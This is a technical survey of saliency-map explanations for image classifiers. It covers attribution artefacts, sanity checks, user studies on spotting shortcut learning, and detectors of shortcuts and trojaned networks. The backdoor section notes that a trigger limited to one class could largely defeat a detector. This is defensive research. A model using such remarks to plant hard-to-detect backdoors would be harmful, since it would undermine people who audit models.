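A one-pixel model shows how a reversal can happen. Let the output be $wx$, where $x = 0.9$ is a bright pixel. In the reversed encoding the pixel's value is $x' = 0.1$, and the same output is $w - wx'$. Gradient times input gives

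$$0.9\,w \quad\text{in the first encoding and}\quad -0.1\,w \quad\text{in the second}$$

After the software takes absolute values, the pixel's score is one ninth of what it was, though the model's output for each picture has not changed. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same two scores. Such methods highlight a pale watermark largely because the usual encoding gives pale colours large numbers.

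### Brightness as the shortcut

The second experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. Clark and colleagues split each picture into hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue, and adjusted the lightness of the whole picture. In the confounded data, half the animal pictures were darker than normal and half the vehicle pictures brighter. In the balanced data, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter brighter. In a third set, every picture had normal lightness.

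The confounded networks relied heavily on the shortcut, with an AUC of 0.97 on data like their training data and 0.64 on balanced data. For these networks, darkness was evidence of an animal and brightness of a vehicle, so a faithful map might be expected to give lightness extra weight in both cases.

Four of the five methods instead gave the lightness values more weight in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of which data the network was trained on. The fifth, the deconvnet, gave lightness slightly more weight in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the confounded networks, which is roughly what a faithful method should do. Clark and colleagues show the distributions for this experiment but not effect sizes like those they gave for the watermark.

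Both experiments used one simple type of network and default settings for the methods. They left out Grad-CAM, as well as occlusion and LIME, which did best in some of the trigger benchmarks. The researchers also did not control what the networks could learn from the animals and vehicles, so these may have scored higher than the watermark in some pictures. The researchers accept that learned associations and novelty influence the maps somewhat, but conclude that conspicuousness influences them far more.

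### Why some maps copy the image

Multiplying the gradient by pixel values is one way a picture's structure can get into its map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the picture dominates this product, especially when most of the picture is black. Even the plain gradient can trace outlines. In a network with a single small filter followed by ReLUs, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding units are active. In a flat area, these units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes, even if the filter's weights are random.

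Guided Backpropagation goes further and approximately reconstructs the image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a small convolutional network with random weights. Consider one patch $y$ of the image and many random filters $w$. A unit is active only if its filter partly matches the patch, so that $w\cdot y > 0$. The active filters differ, but all have a positive component along $y$, so their average points in the direction of $y$.

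The backward signals $v$ that reach these units are positive about half the time and negative otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation keeps both kinds, which cancel out and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative ones, so nothing cancels and the result for the patch is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v,0)\big]\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot[w\cdot y>0]\big]\ \propto\ y$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random weights and the inner bracket is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Putting the patches together gives back the image, whichever class the user asked about. The deconvnet behaves similarly in networks with max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window.

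With a trained network, Guided Backpropagation and deconvnet maps partly copy the input image. The network's early filters respond mainly to edges, so plain areas drop out and the map looks like a clean drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues tested this on a trained VGG-16 by altering a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same but the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

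Many versions of LRP have a related defect. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced it to rules that pass back only positive shares of the score. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its share to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that lower layer. For the class "cat", the whole score starts at the first unit in the top layer, and for "dog" it starts at the second.

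| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.5002 and 0.4998 | 0.4998 and 0.5002 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two classes to a fifth of what it was. After five layers the maps are practically identical, whatever the upper layers contribute. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed on 150% and −50% instead, the difference would double at every layer.

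Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Maps for the correct class and for a random class were almost identical for most of the modified backward passes they tested, including LRP-αβ with its most common settings. DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input did not have this defect. A network's upper layers combine local patterns into a decision, so a method that barely depends on those layers cannot show whether the network uses a tag or merely detects its edges. This probably helps explain why most of the methods tested by Casper and colleagues did not beat an edge detector.

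### Resetting the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test that can catch methods whose maps highlight features the model does not use. The test replaces a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down. If a map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what those layers had learned. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

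The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after they reset several blocks of layers in a large photograph classifier, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. Displaying only absolute values therefore shows the part of the map that depends least on the network.

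A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Their Guided Backpropagation maps still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, and their integrated-gradients maps showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them.

Later work corrected part of this account. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers changed. In their own tests, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer, and several other methods that modify the backward pass also failed.

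Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images caused some of the failures. If an image contains only a digit on a black background, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight the digit. They put a digit and another shape in the same image, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to classify and gave a different map for a random network.

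These examples show that the method's maps can depend on training, but Yona and Greenfeld do not score them over many images. The examples also fit Nie and colleagues' theory that trained convolutional layers filter out some parts of the picture. A network trained only on digits may filter out the other shape in its early layers. A tag that the early layers detect and the later layers ignore is a harder case.

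Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which often does badly in it. Their simplest argument is that a method producing pure noise would do extremely well, because two noise maps never resemble each other. The similarity index SSIM contains the factor

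$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the scores vary within each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far they vary together, and $C$ is a small constant. For unrelated noise $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero, so the similarity is close to its minimum. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they pass so easily.

They also argue that resetting the upper layers does not change everything. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map should not highlight the grass before or after the reset. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers also carry much of the signal past the reset weights. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits remained clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

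They also compared methods by replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies and recording how far the prediction fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This shows that the methods can find regions that matter, but not that they can tell a tag the network uses from one it ignores, because blurring the main object would damage almost any prediction.

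Neither critique rejects the premise that a map should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether resetting the weights has any effect on the map. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favour. Researchers still sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly after randomisation and takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees, but noise would also have passed the test.

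### Better-located maps

Some developers try to improve maps by changing how they train the network. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examines one such method, using a ResNet-50 that classifies three types of tumour in 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. The method adds a term to the training error that rewards the network when flipping or cropping a scan changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, and although the training does not use these outlines, the team could use them to check which areas the maps highlighted.

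The table compares ordinary training with the added term, averaged over five splits of the patients.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of total score in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
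| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The second and third rows measure location, and both improved. The last three measure faithfulness by restoring or removing parts of the scan in order of their scores and tracking how the prediction changes. One improved, one got worse and one did not change. Akter and colleagues conclude that a map can move closer to the tumour without becoming a generally better account of what the network uses.

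This matters especially for these scans because earlier work had shown that a classifier can predict the tumour type from other parts of the picture. The choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy both give clues. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time. Yet the map's brightest point lay in the tumour in only 7% of scans after ordinary training and 13% after training with the added term. A map centred on the tumour might reassure a doctor even if the network still depended on the slice.

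The evidence is limited to one dataset, one type of network, one map method and one random seed. The differences in the insertion and deletion scores are smaller than the variation between patient groups, and all three faithfulness scores depend on how the software replaces the removed pixels. The results show only that better location does not prove better faithfulness, not that the added term made the maps less faithful. Developers or attackers can also deliberately create models that give misleading maps.

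## What people conclude from the maps

A map that correctly marks a shortcut helps only if someone who sees it decides that the network needs fixing. Researchers have tested this step by showing people maps from networks with known faults and asking them to judge the networks or predict their answers. In the tests closest to real debugging, many participants noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place but did not firmly reject the network.

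### A quality check on dog classifiers

In their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality-assurance testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The networks identified ten dog breeds. Participants saw pictures of four breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready to be sold. They also gave a reason, in their own words or by choosing from four ready-made answers.

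One network was normal, and another had learned from pictures in which each breed had its own background, so every beagle was in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees was in snow. The test pictures had the same backgrounds.

| Method | Normal network, median | Normal network, mean | Background network, median | Background network, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
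| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants clearly preferred the normal network. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty network slightly higher on average than the normal one. For all three methods, most participants said they based their rating of the faulty network on the map not highlighting the part of the image they expected. The ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the faulty network.

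They gave much lower ratings to a network trained on random labels, with medians of 1 or 2. Their main reason was that its predictions were wrong. A misidentified dog is an obvious error, whereas a map that highlights snow only suggests that the network reached a correct answer in an odd way.

The study had no group that saw the predictions without maps. Dogs that always appear in front of the same canyon might look suspicious even without maps, so the maps may not be the only cause of the lower ratings.

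### Warning people about shortcuts

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added that comparison. Its 200 participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the network might rely on a shortcut and told the others nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept activation scores, a ranking of influential training examples, or only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

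| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the faulty network only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The median with SmoothGrad was also 3 among people who had been warned. Only people who had been warned and saw concept activation scores rejected the faulty network, with a median rating of 2.

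Concept activation probably did better because it gives the shortcut its own score. Someone who has been warned can look up the score for "tag", while a SmoothGrad user has to find the tag among scattered bright dots and decide whether it is bright enough to matter.

These medians don't show whether the testers disagreed. The median can be 3 when half of them reject a network and half approve it, or when everyone is undecided. A split would be far more useful to a company, because a few firm objections could be enough to start an investigation.

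### Predicting a network's answers

Researchers can also test what people learn from maps by asking them to predict the network's outputs for new images. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar pictures and the network's outputs for them. Half of the participants also saw maps of those 12 pictures, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. All participants earned 50 pence per correct prediction.

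Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without were right 55.1% of the time. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than a person who always answered "yes", who would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs.

Participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

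The maps also influenced which features people thought about. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants what the network was sensitive to. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of those named by people with maps and 55% of those named by people without. The rest were general properties such as background, colour and image quality. If a network relies on blur or brightness, a map could therefore make its user less likely to think of the real cause.

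Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. These figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. The benefits were most consistent when people had to detect a bias or a bug. Müller counts both dog-classifier studies as favourable because participants rated the faulty networks lower.

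Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which people had to predict a network's answers. Whether the maps helped depended on the fault. They helped when the network had a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when the network kept confusing two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers.

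Colin and colleagues also tested maps that marked conspicuous parts of the picture without using the network. People who saw these maps predicted the network's answers less well than people who saw no map. Guided Backpropagation and similar methods partly copy the input image, so their maps could also make people's predictions worse.

Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked people to check a network's labels instead of judging the network. Müller reports that maps did not help people decide whether a photograph of an everyday object matched its label, and that AI experts gained no more from them than laypeople. The maps made people less accurate on deliberately altered photographs of easily confused breeds. Müller suggests that people who could not identify the animal themselves were more likely to accept the network's wrong answer when it came with a map.

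### Seeing a shortcut that is not there

People can also misread a map in the other direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a test with 50 people and networks trained on photographs with captions written on them. The networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption. Participants looked at SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

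For one of the networks, participants tended to believe that the caption mattered more, so they suspected a shortcut that the network hardly used. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking how sure they were would not have identified the mistakes.

The choice of explanation method can affect whether people notice that a network relies on an artefact in the data. In a study by Achtibat and colleagues (2023), which Müller also covers, people judged whether a network did so. Grad-CAM maps helped them, but with integrated gradients they did no better than chance. The maps were also more useful for showing that a network relied on the artefact than for ruling it out.

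### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians notice a faulty model while using it to help diagnose patients. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure with the help of a model's predictions. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

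Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they were given a sound model's predictions and explanations. Biased models seriously reduced their accuracy, and explanations did not restore it. The biased models' explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

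The clinicians in this trial were therefore shown evidence that a model for lung disease was responding to bone, but their job was to diagnose a patient, and someone doing that may not ask why the model responds this way.

Maps may add little to a model's prediction even when nobody has planted a bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

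### Where readers go wrong

Readers can recognise a fault only if they know what a good map would have looked like. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people compare a map with the regions they would have marked themselves. The researchers asked people to outline the parts of 89 photographs that they considered important for a given label. Other participants guessed which label a ResNet-50 would choose for the same photographs, with or without a map.

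If people read maps this way, they will tend to accept any map centred on the object, even when the network relies on the object's size, as the ovary network did. With an unfamiliar kind of image, they may have no clear expectation to compare the map with.

There is some direct evidence that well-placed maps make people agree with a network too easily. Müller cites a study by Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) in which such maps led people to agree with a network whether or not it was right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested maps and written explanations in a clinical setting and similarly found that when the AI's answer was wrong, a correct explanation misled people into agreeing with it.

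Correct predictions can have the same effect. Müller reports that participants in research by Balayn and colleagues (2022) assumed the features a network used were relevant when its prediction was right and irrelevant when it was wrong. A shortcut usually gives right answers on the developer's own data, so this assumption would make it look legitimate.

One image is rarely enough to identify a shortcut, so the reader also has to notice what many images have in common and realise that it is a problem. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested this with example pictures instead of maps. The 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Next to each decision, they saw five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original photograph, this suggested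 that the AI was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Even so, they rated the AI 55.0 out of 100 on average when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only five participants rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher, while 14 did the opposite. When the photographs differed in how far the person was from the tracks, which does matter, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

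Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged which features were relevant to danger, an easier question than which features the AI used. They may therefore have ignored the background as irrelevant. The repetition was also unusually obvious in this experiment. A real network might respond to sunny weather or rural scenery, and no two of its example pictures would have exactly the same background.

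Müller notes that some professional developers made a different mistake. They stopped searching once a few maps seemed to reveal a problem, so they could miss other faults, and they did not know whether the one they had found affected the whole dataset.

### Who took part and what they had to do

Most of these results come from people who would not be responsible for checking a network. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople, while 9% used experts in the subject of the images and 6% used AI experts. Participants in the two dog-classifier studies were somewhat more like the people who do this work. More than 80% of those in the first study had experience with machine learning. The second, by Adebayo and colleagues, had 200 participants, including 51 machine learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. The published medians combine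 all 200.

Many people can check a dog's breed label for themselves, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why participants relied on the predictions more than the maps. People who can't judge the labels, such as an engineer looking at knee radiographs, might pay more attention to the maps, but they would also find it harder to tell whether a highlighted region was medically relevant.

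The rating task may make participants look more careless than they were. An engineer who saw a highlighted background could change it and run the network again, but the participants could only choose a number. Since maps often highlight features that a network does not use, a participant could reasonably have chosen 3 to mean that the network needed more tests.

In other respects, the experiments were easier than real work. Participants only had to evaluate a network, and the researchers in the first study had chosen test images for the faulty dog classifier that all contained its shortcut. An engineer might have to look through thousands of images with no reason to expect a fault. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 65 were experiments, two were interviews and one examined a sample of people's work. There is therefore little evidence about how often maps lead engineers to find unknown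 faults in practice.

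## Detecting problems by comparing many maps

Participants in these studies had only a few maps to go on. A computer can compare thousands, and this is the best argument for using maps at all, because a pattern too faint to see in one map may be clear in the average of many. Suppose the score of region $i$ in image $x$ is

$$R_i(x) = s_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i(x)$$

where $s_i$ reflects what the network uses, $b_i$ is an error that repeats in every image, and $\varepsilon_i(x)$ varies randomly between images. Averaging $n$ maps divides the typical size of the random part by $\sqrt n$. If relying on a hospital tag raises the score of one corner by 0.2 and the random part has a standard deviation of 1, nobody would notice the tag in a single map. In an average of 400 maps the random part shrinks to 0.05, a quarter of the effect. The repeated error $b_i$ does not shrink, so it also matters what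 the maps are compared with.

### Clustering the maps of one network

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, in the study that exposed the copyright tag on horse photographs. It sorts one network's maps into groups of similar maps, in four steps:

1. Compute a map for every image, usually within one class, and shrink it. Shrinking saves time and makes small shifts matter less.
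2. Measure how similar each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is, for example with $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and set the similarity to zero unless the two are near neighbours.
3. Use these similarities to give each map a few coordinates, so that similar maps lie close together.
4. Cluster the coordinates or plot them in two dimensions, and have a person inspect the groups.

The third step uses the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Multiplying a list of numbers, one per map, by $D^{-1}S$ replaces each number with a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are lists that this averaging hardly changes, so similar maps get similar numbers. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, averaging does not change a list with 1 for one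 group and 0 for the other.

Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with a digit classifier. Half the zeros in its data were red, and all the remaining digits were white. The maps for zeros formed two clusters, one where the network used the colour and one where it used the shape.

SpRAy needs no list of suspected shortcuts, so it comes closest of these methods to discovering unknown ones. But a cluster does not necessarily indicate a fault. Horses photographed from the side and from the front might also form two clusters, and only a person can judge which differences matter. Critical Data's toolkit documentation, *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, advises against using the method with very few images or with maps that are very noisy or poorly aligned.

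### An independent test of SpRAy

In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify which images contain a shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of nine biased versions of five datasets. Apart from the ovary images, each version had 1,000 training and validation images. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut predicted the class in 98% of images, which left ten exceptions in each class. In the "asymmetric" versions, one class was evenly split and the other had ten exceptions.

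SpRAy's labels divided each dataset into four groups, by class and by whether the shortcut was present. The table shows the share of correct labels in the least accurate group.

| Task and shortcut | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; background brightness | 82% | 98% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 20% | No usable labels |
| Blond hair; gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
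| Cancer in tissue; colour cast of the hospital's images | Labels for one class only | 65% |

The figure was 63% for the ovary images, where the shortcut is the follicle's size. In the worst case, SpRAy put 30 faces in the group of non-smiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there.

The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's original success was finding a mark in the corner. But this test was harder than finding a tag that is either present or absent, because every picture had a watermark, only its opacity varied, and there were very few exceptions to learn from.

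Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. SpRAy spared them from reading thousands of maps, but they still had to read many plots. They tried many settings, and the choice of network layer to take the scores from mattered most. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results.

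Some of SpRAy's failures would interest an engineer who was not looking for a specific problem. On the tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples. On the faces, it often grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treated these features as distractions and did not test whether the networks relied on them, but both could be shortcuts that nobody planted.

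The maps did not have to be readable to give good clusters. On the face photographs, clear maps often gave poor clusters, while rough-looking maps of the squares gave very good ones. Good clustering seems to depend on maps being consistent within a group and different between groups. This removes one obstacle to detecting problems, since a computer can use a pattern that a person would take for noise.

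### Repairing a network with the labels

Many methods for removing a shortcut require labels showing which images contain it. Delzer and Bender compared four such methods, with true labels and with SpRAy's labels, and a fifth method that needs no labels. The table shows average group accuracy, which counts all four groups equally, averaged over the five dataset versions for which SpRAy gave usable labels.

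| Correction | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data (DFR) | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Give more weight to groups with high error (Group DRO) | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Remove the shortcut's direction from an inner layer (P-ClArC) | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Add altered images that an expert has labelled (CFKD) | 85.0% | Not needed |

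SpRAy's labels preserved much of the benefit on average, but wrong labels can reduce accuracy. On the ovary images, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. The individual figures are unstable because most of the validation sets had only two images in each rare group.

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, but it had an advantage because the test used a second network, trained on unbiased data, in place of a human expert to label the altered images. A real user would need a person who can label them correctly.

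### Comparing output classes on clean images

SpRAy can't group triggered images if there are none. Two older detectors instead look for traces of backdoor training in a network's response to clean images.

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, computed a gradient map of each clean image for every output class, so a traffic-sign network with 43 classes produced 43 maps per image. They used the logit and passed back only positive signals. They expected the target class to stand out because its map would be bright only in a compact spot, and in the same spot for every image. Three numbers measure this for a map $M$:

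- Sparseness is the total score, $\sum |M_{ij}|$.
- Smoothness is $\sum |\nabla^2 M_{ij}|$, where $\nabla^2$ compares each pixel with its neighbours.
- Persistence counts the pixels that are bright in some images' maps but not in others, after converting each map to black and white.

A low value is suspicious in all three cases. A weighted sum gives each class $c$ a single score $f_c$, and the detector checks how far this lies below the median:

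$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|f_c - \text{median}(f)|}{\text{median}\big(|f-\text{median}(f)|\big)}$$

An index above 2 marks the class as a likely target. On traffic signs, the untampered network scored 1.34 and the networks with one of 20 square triggers scored between 3.04 and 4.03. Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, missed the largest ones and took about ten times as long.

These results provide little evidence about false alarms, because Huang and colleagues tested only one untampered network per dataset. The one for handwritten digits scored 1.77, not far below the threshold. Every backdoor on a dataset also had the same target class. Detection depended on combining the three numbers. In one example, persistence alone flagged two wrong classes along with the right one, while sparseness and smoothness alone flagged nothing. The weights differed between the two datasets, and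 a defender with one suspicious network would not know which weights to use.

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, scored neurons near the network's output instead of scoring pixels. For each class, they took clean images and measured how much each neuron contributed to that class, even when the network predicted a different one. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to very high values, a few at a time, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. In a backdoored network, accuracy tends to fall sharply for the target class because a few neurons respond to the trigger. They trained a second network on these accuracy curves from hundreds of networks, labelled as backdoored or normal, to tell the two kinds apart.

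The table gives the AUC of Neural Cleanse and of one version of this detector. The last three collections come from TrojAI, an American government programme on backdoor detection, and each contains at least 1,000 traffic-sign networks.

| Collection | Counterfactual attributions | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1: polygon triggers | 0.89 | 0.50 |
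| TrojAI round 2: polygons and photo filters | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3: as round 2, with networks trained to resist small alterations | 0.72 | 0.61 |

A similar version, tested on the second round, had an AUC of 0.83 for polygons but 0.65 for filters, which change the colours of the whole picture. Its AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on images from every class and 0.55 when the trigger worked on only one. An attacker could therefore almost defeat this detector by limiting the backdoor to one class of images, such as stop signs.

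NeuronInspect relies even more on old-fashioned triggers. It detected a faint pattern covering the whole image, but with an index of only 2.24. Its persistence score assumes that a trigger stays in the same place, but the TrojAI polygons can appear in different positions. Some newer attacks tailor the trigger to each image or slightly warp the picture, so the maps may have no bright spot in common. Both detectors are best seen as early evidence that clean images can contain traces of a backdoor, rather than as a current defence.

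### OSCAR: comparing three networks

A normal network for comparison would show which features of a map are unusual. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations*, built a method called OSCAR around this idea. It tests whether a network relies on cues linked to a known attribute, such as the patient's sex, and shows where those cues are. The steps are:

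1. Train a baseline network on the same task, using data in which the attribute does not predict the label.
2. Train an attribute network on the same images to predict the attribute itself.
3. Compute maps from the baseline, attribute and tested networks for every image in a separate test set.
4. Divide each map into blocks, average the scores in each block, and rank the blocks from most to least important.
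5. Take each block's median rank over all images, which gives one "rank profile" per network.
6. Measure how closely the profiles of the tested and attribute networks agree beyond what the baseline explains.

Ranking means that stretching a map's brightness range has no effect. Taking the median over many images removes much of the noise.

The last step uses a partial correlation. If $\rho_{TA}$ is the correlation between the tested and attribute networks' profiles, and $\rho_{TB}$ and $\rho_{AB}$ are their correlations with the baseline, then

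$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA}-\rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose $\rho_{TA}$ is 0.6. If the correlations with the baseline are 0.8 and 0.75, the partial correlation is zero, because the baseline accounts for all the agreement. This could happen if all three networks focus on the middle of the picture. If the correlations with the baseline are 0.2 and 0.1, the partial correlation is about 0.59, and the tested network probably shares cues with the attribute network.

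To check whether a correlation could be due to chance, OSCAR shuffles the blocks 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the original. It also resamples the test images to estimate the uncertainty.

### What OSCAR found

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks: recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA), detecting fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs (CheXpert), and detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (ADNI). The attribute was always gender or sex, and they made it a very strong shortcut. For example, of the 10,000 training photographs of faces, only 25 showed blond men and only 25 showed women who were not blond.

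The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for radiographs and 0.89 for brain scans. They remained stable when the team retrained the networks with different random seeds, although individual maps vary between training runs.

The significance test probably overstates the certainty. For ResNet-50, the team stretched Grad-CAM maps of only 49 cells and then divided them into as many as 256 blocks, so neighbouring blocks have nearly the same score. Shuffling treats these blocks as independent. Two unrelated profiles would typically have a correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative, with 256 independent blocks, and about 0.14 with 49. The difference hardly matters for a correlation of 0.96, but it could make a weak correlation look significant.

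Weakening the shortcut gave better evidence. As the team raised the share of exceptions in the training images to as much as 40%, the partial correlation fell towards zero for radiographs and became negative for faces. The networks also became more accurate on their worst group, so OSCAR's result changed along with their behaviour.

A common alternative test, which checks whether a simple classifier can read the attribute from a network's inner layers, did not distinguish biased networks from balanced ones. For faces, the classifier's AUC was 0.98 on the most biased ResNet-50 and 0.97 on the balanced one. A network can contain information about gender without using it to judge hair colour, and OSCAR is better at detecting whether the network uses it.

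OSCAR also splits the partial correlation into a contribution from each block. In the biased face networks, the lower face contributed strongly, while in the radiographs the contributions spread across the image. A positive contribution can be misleading because it arises when the tested and attribute networks both rank a block higher than the baseline predicts, but also when both rank it lower. Hair could therefore score highly because both networks make little use of it.

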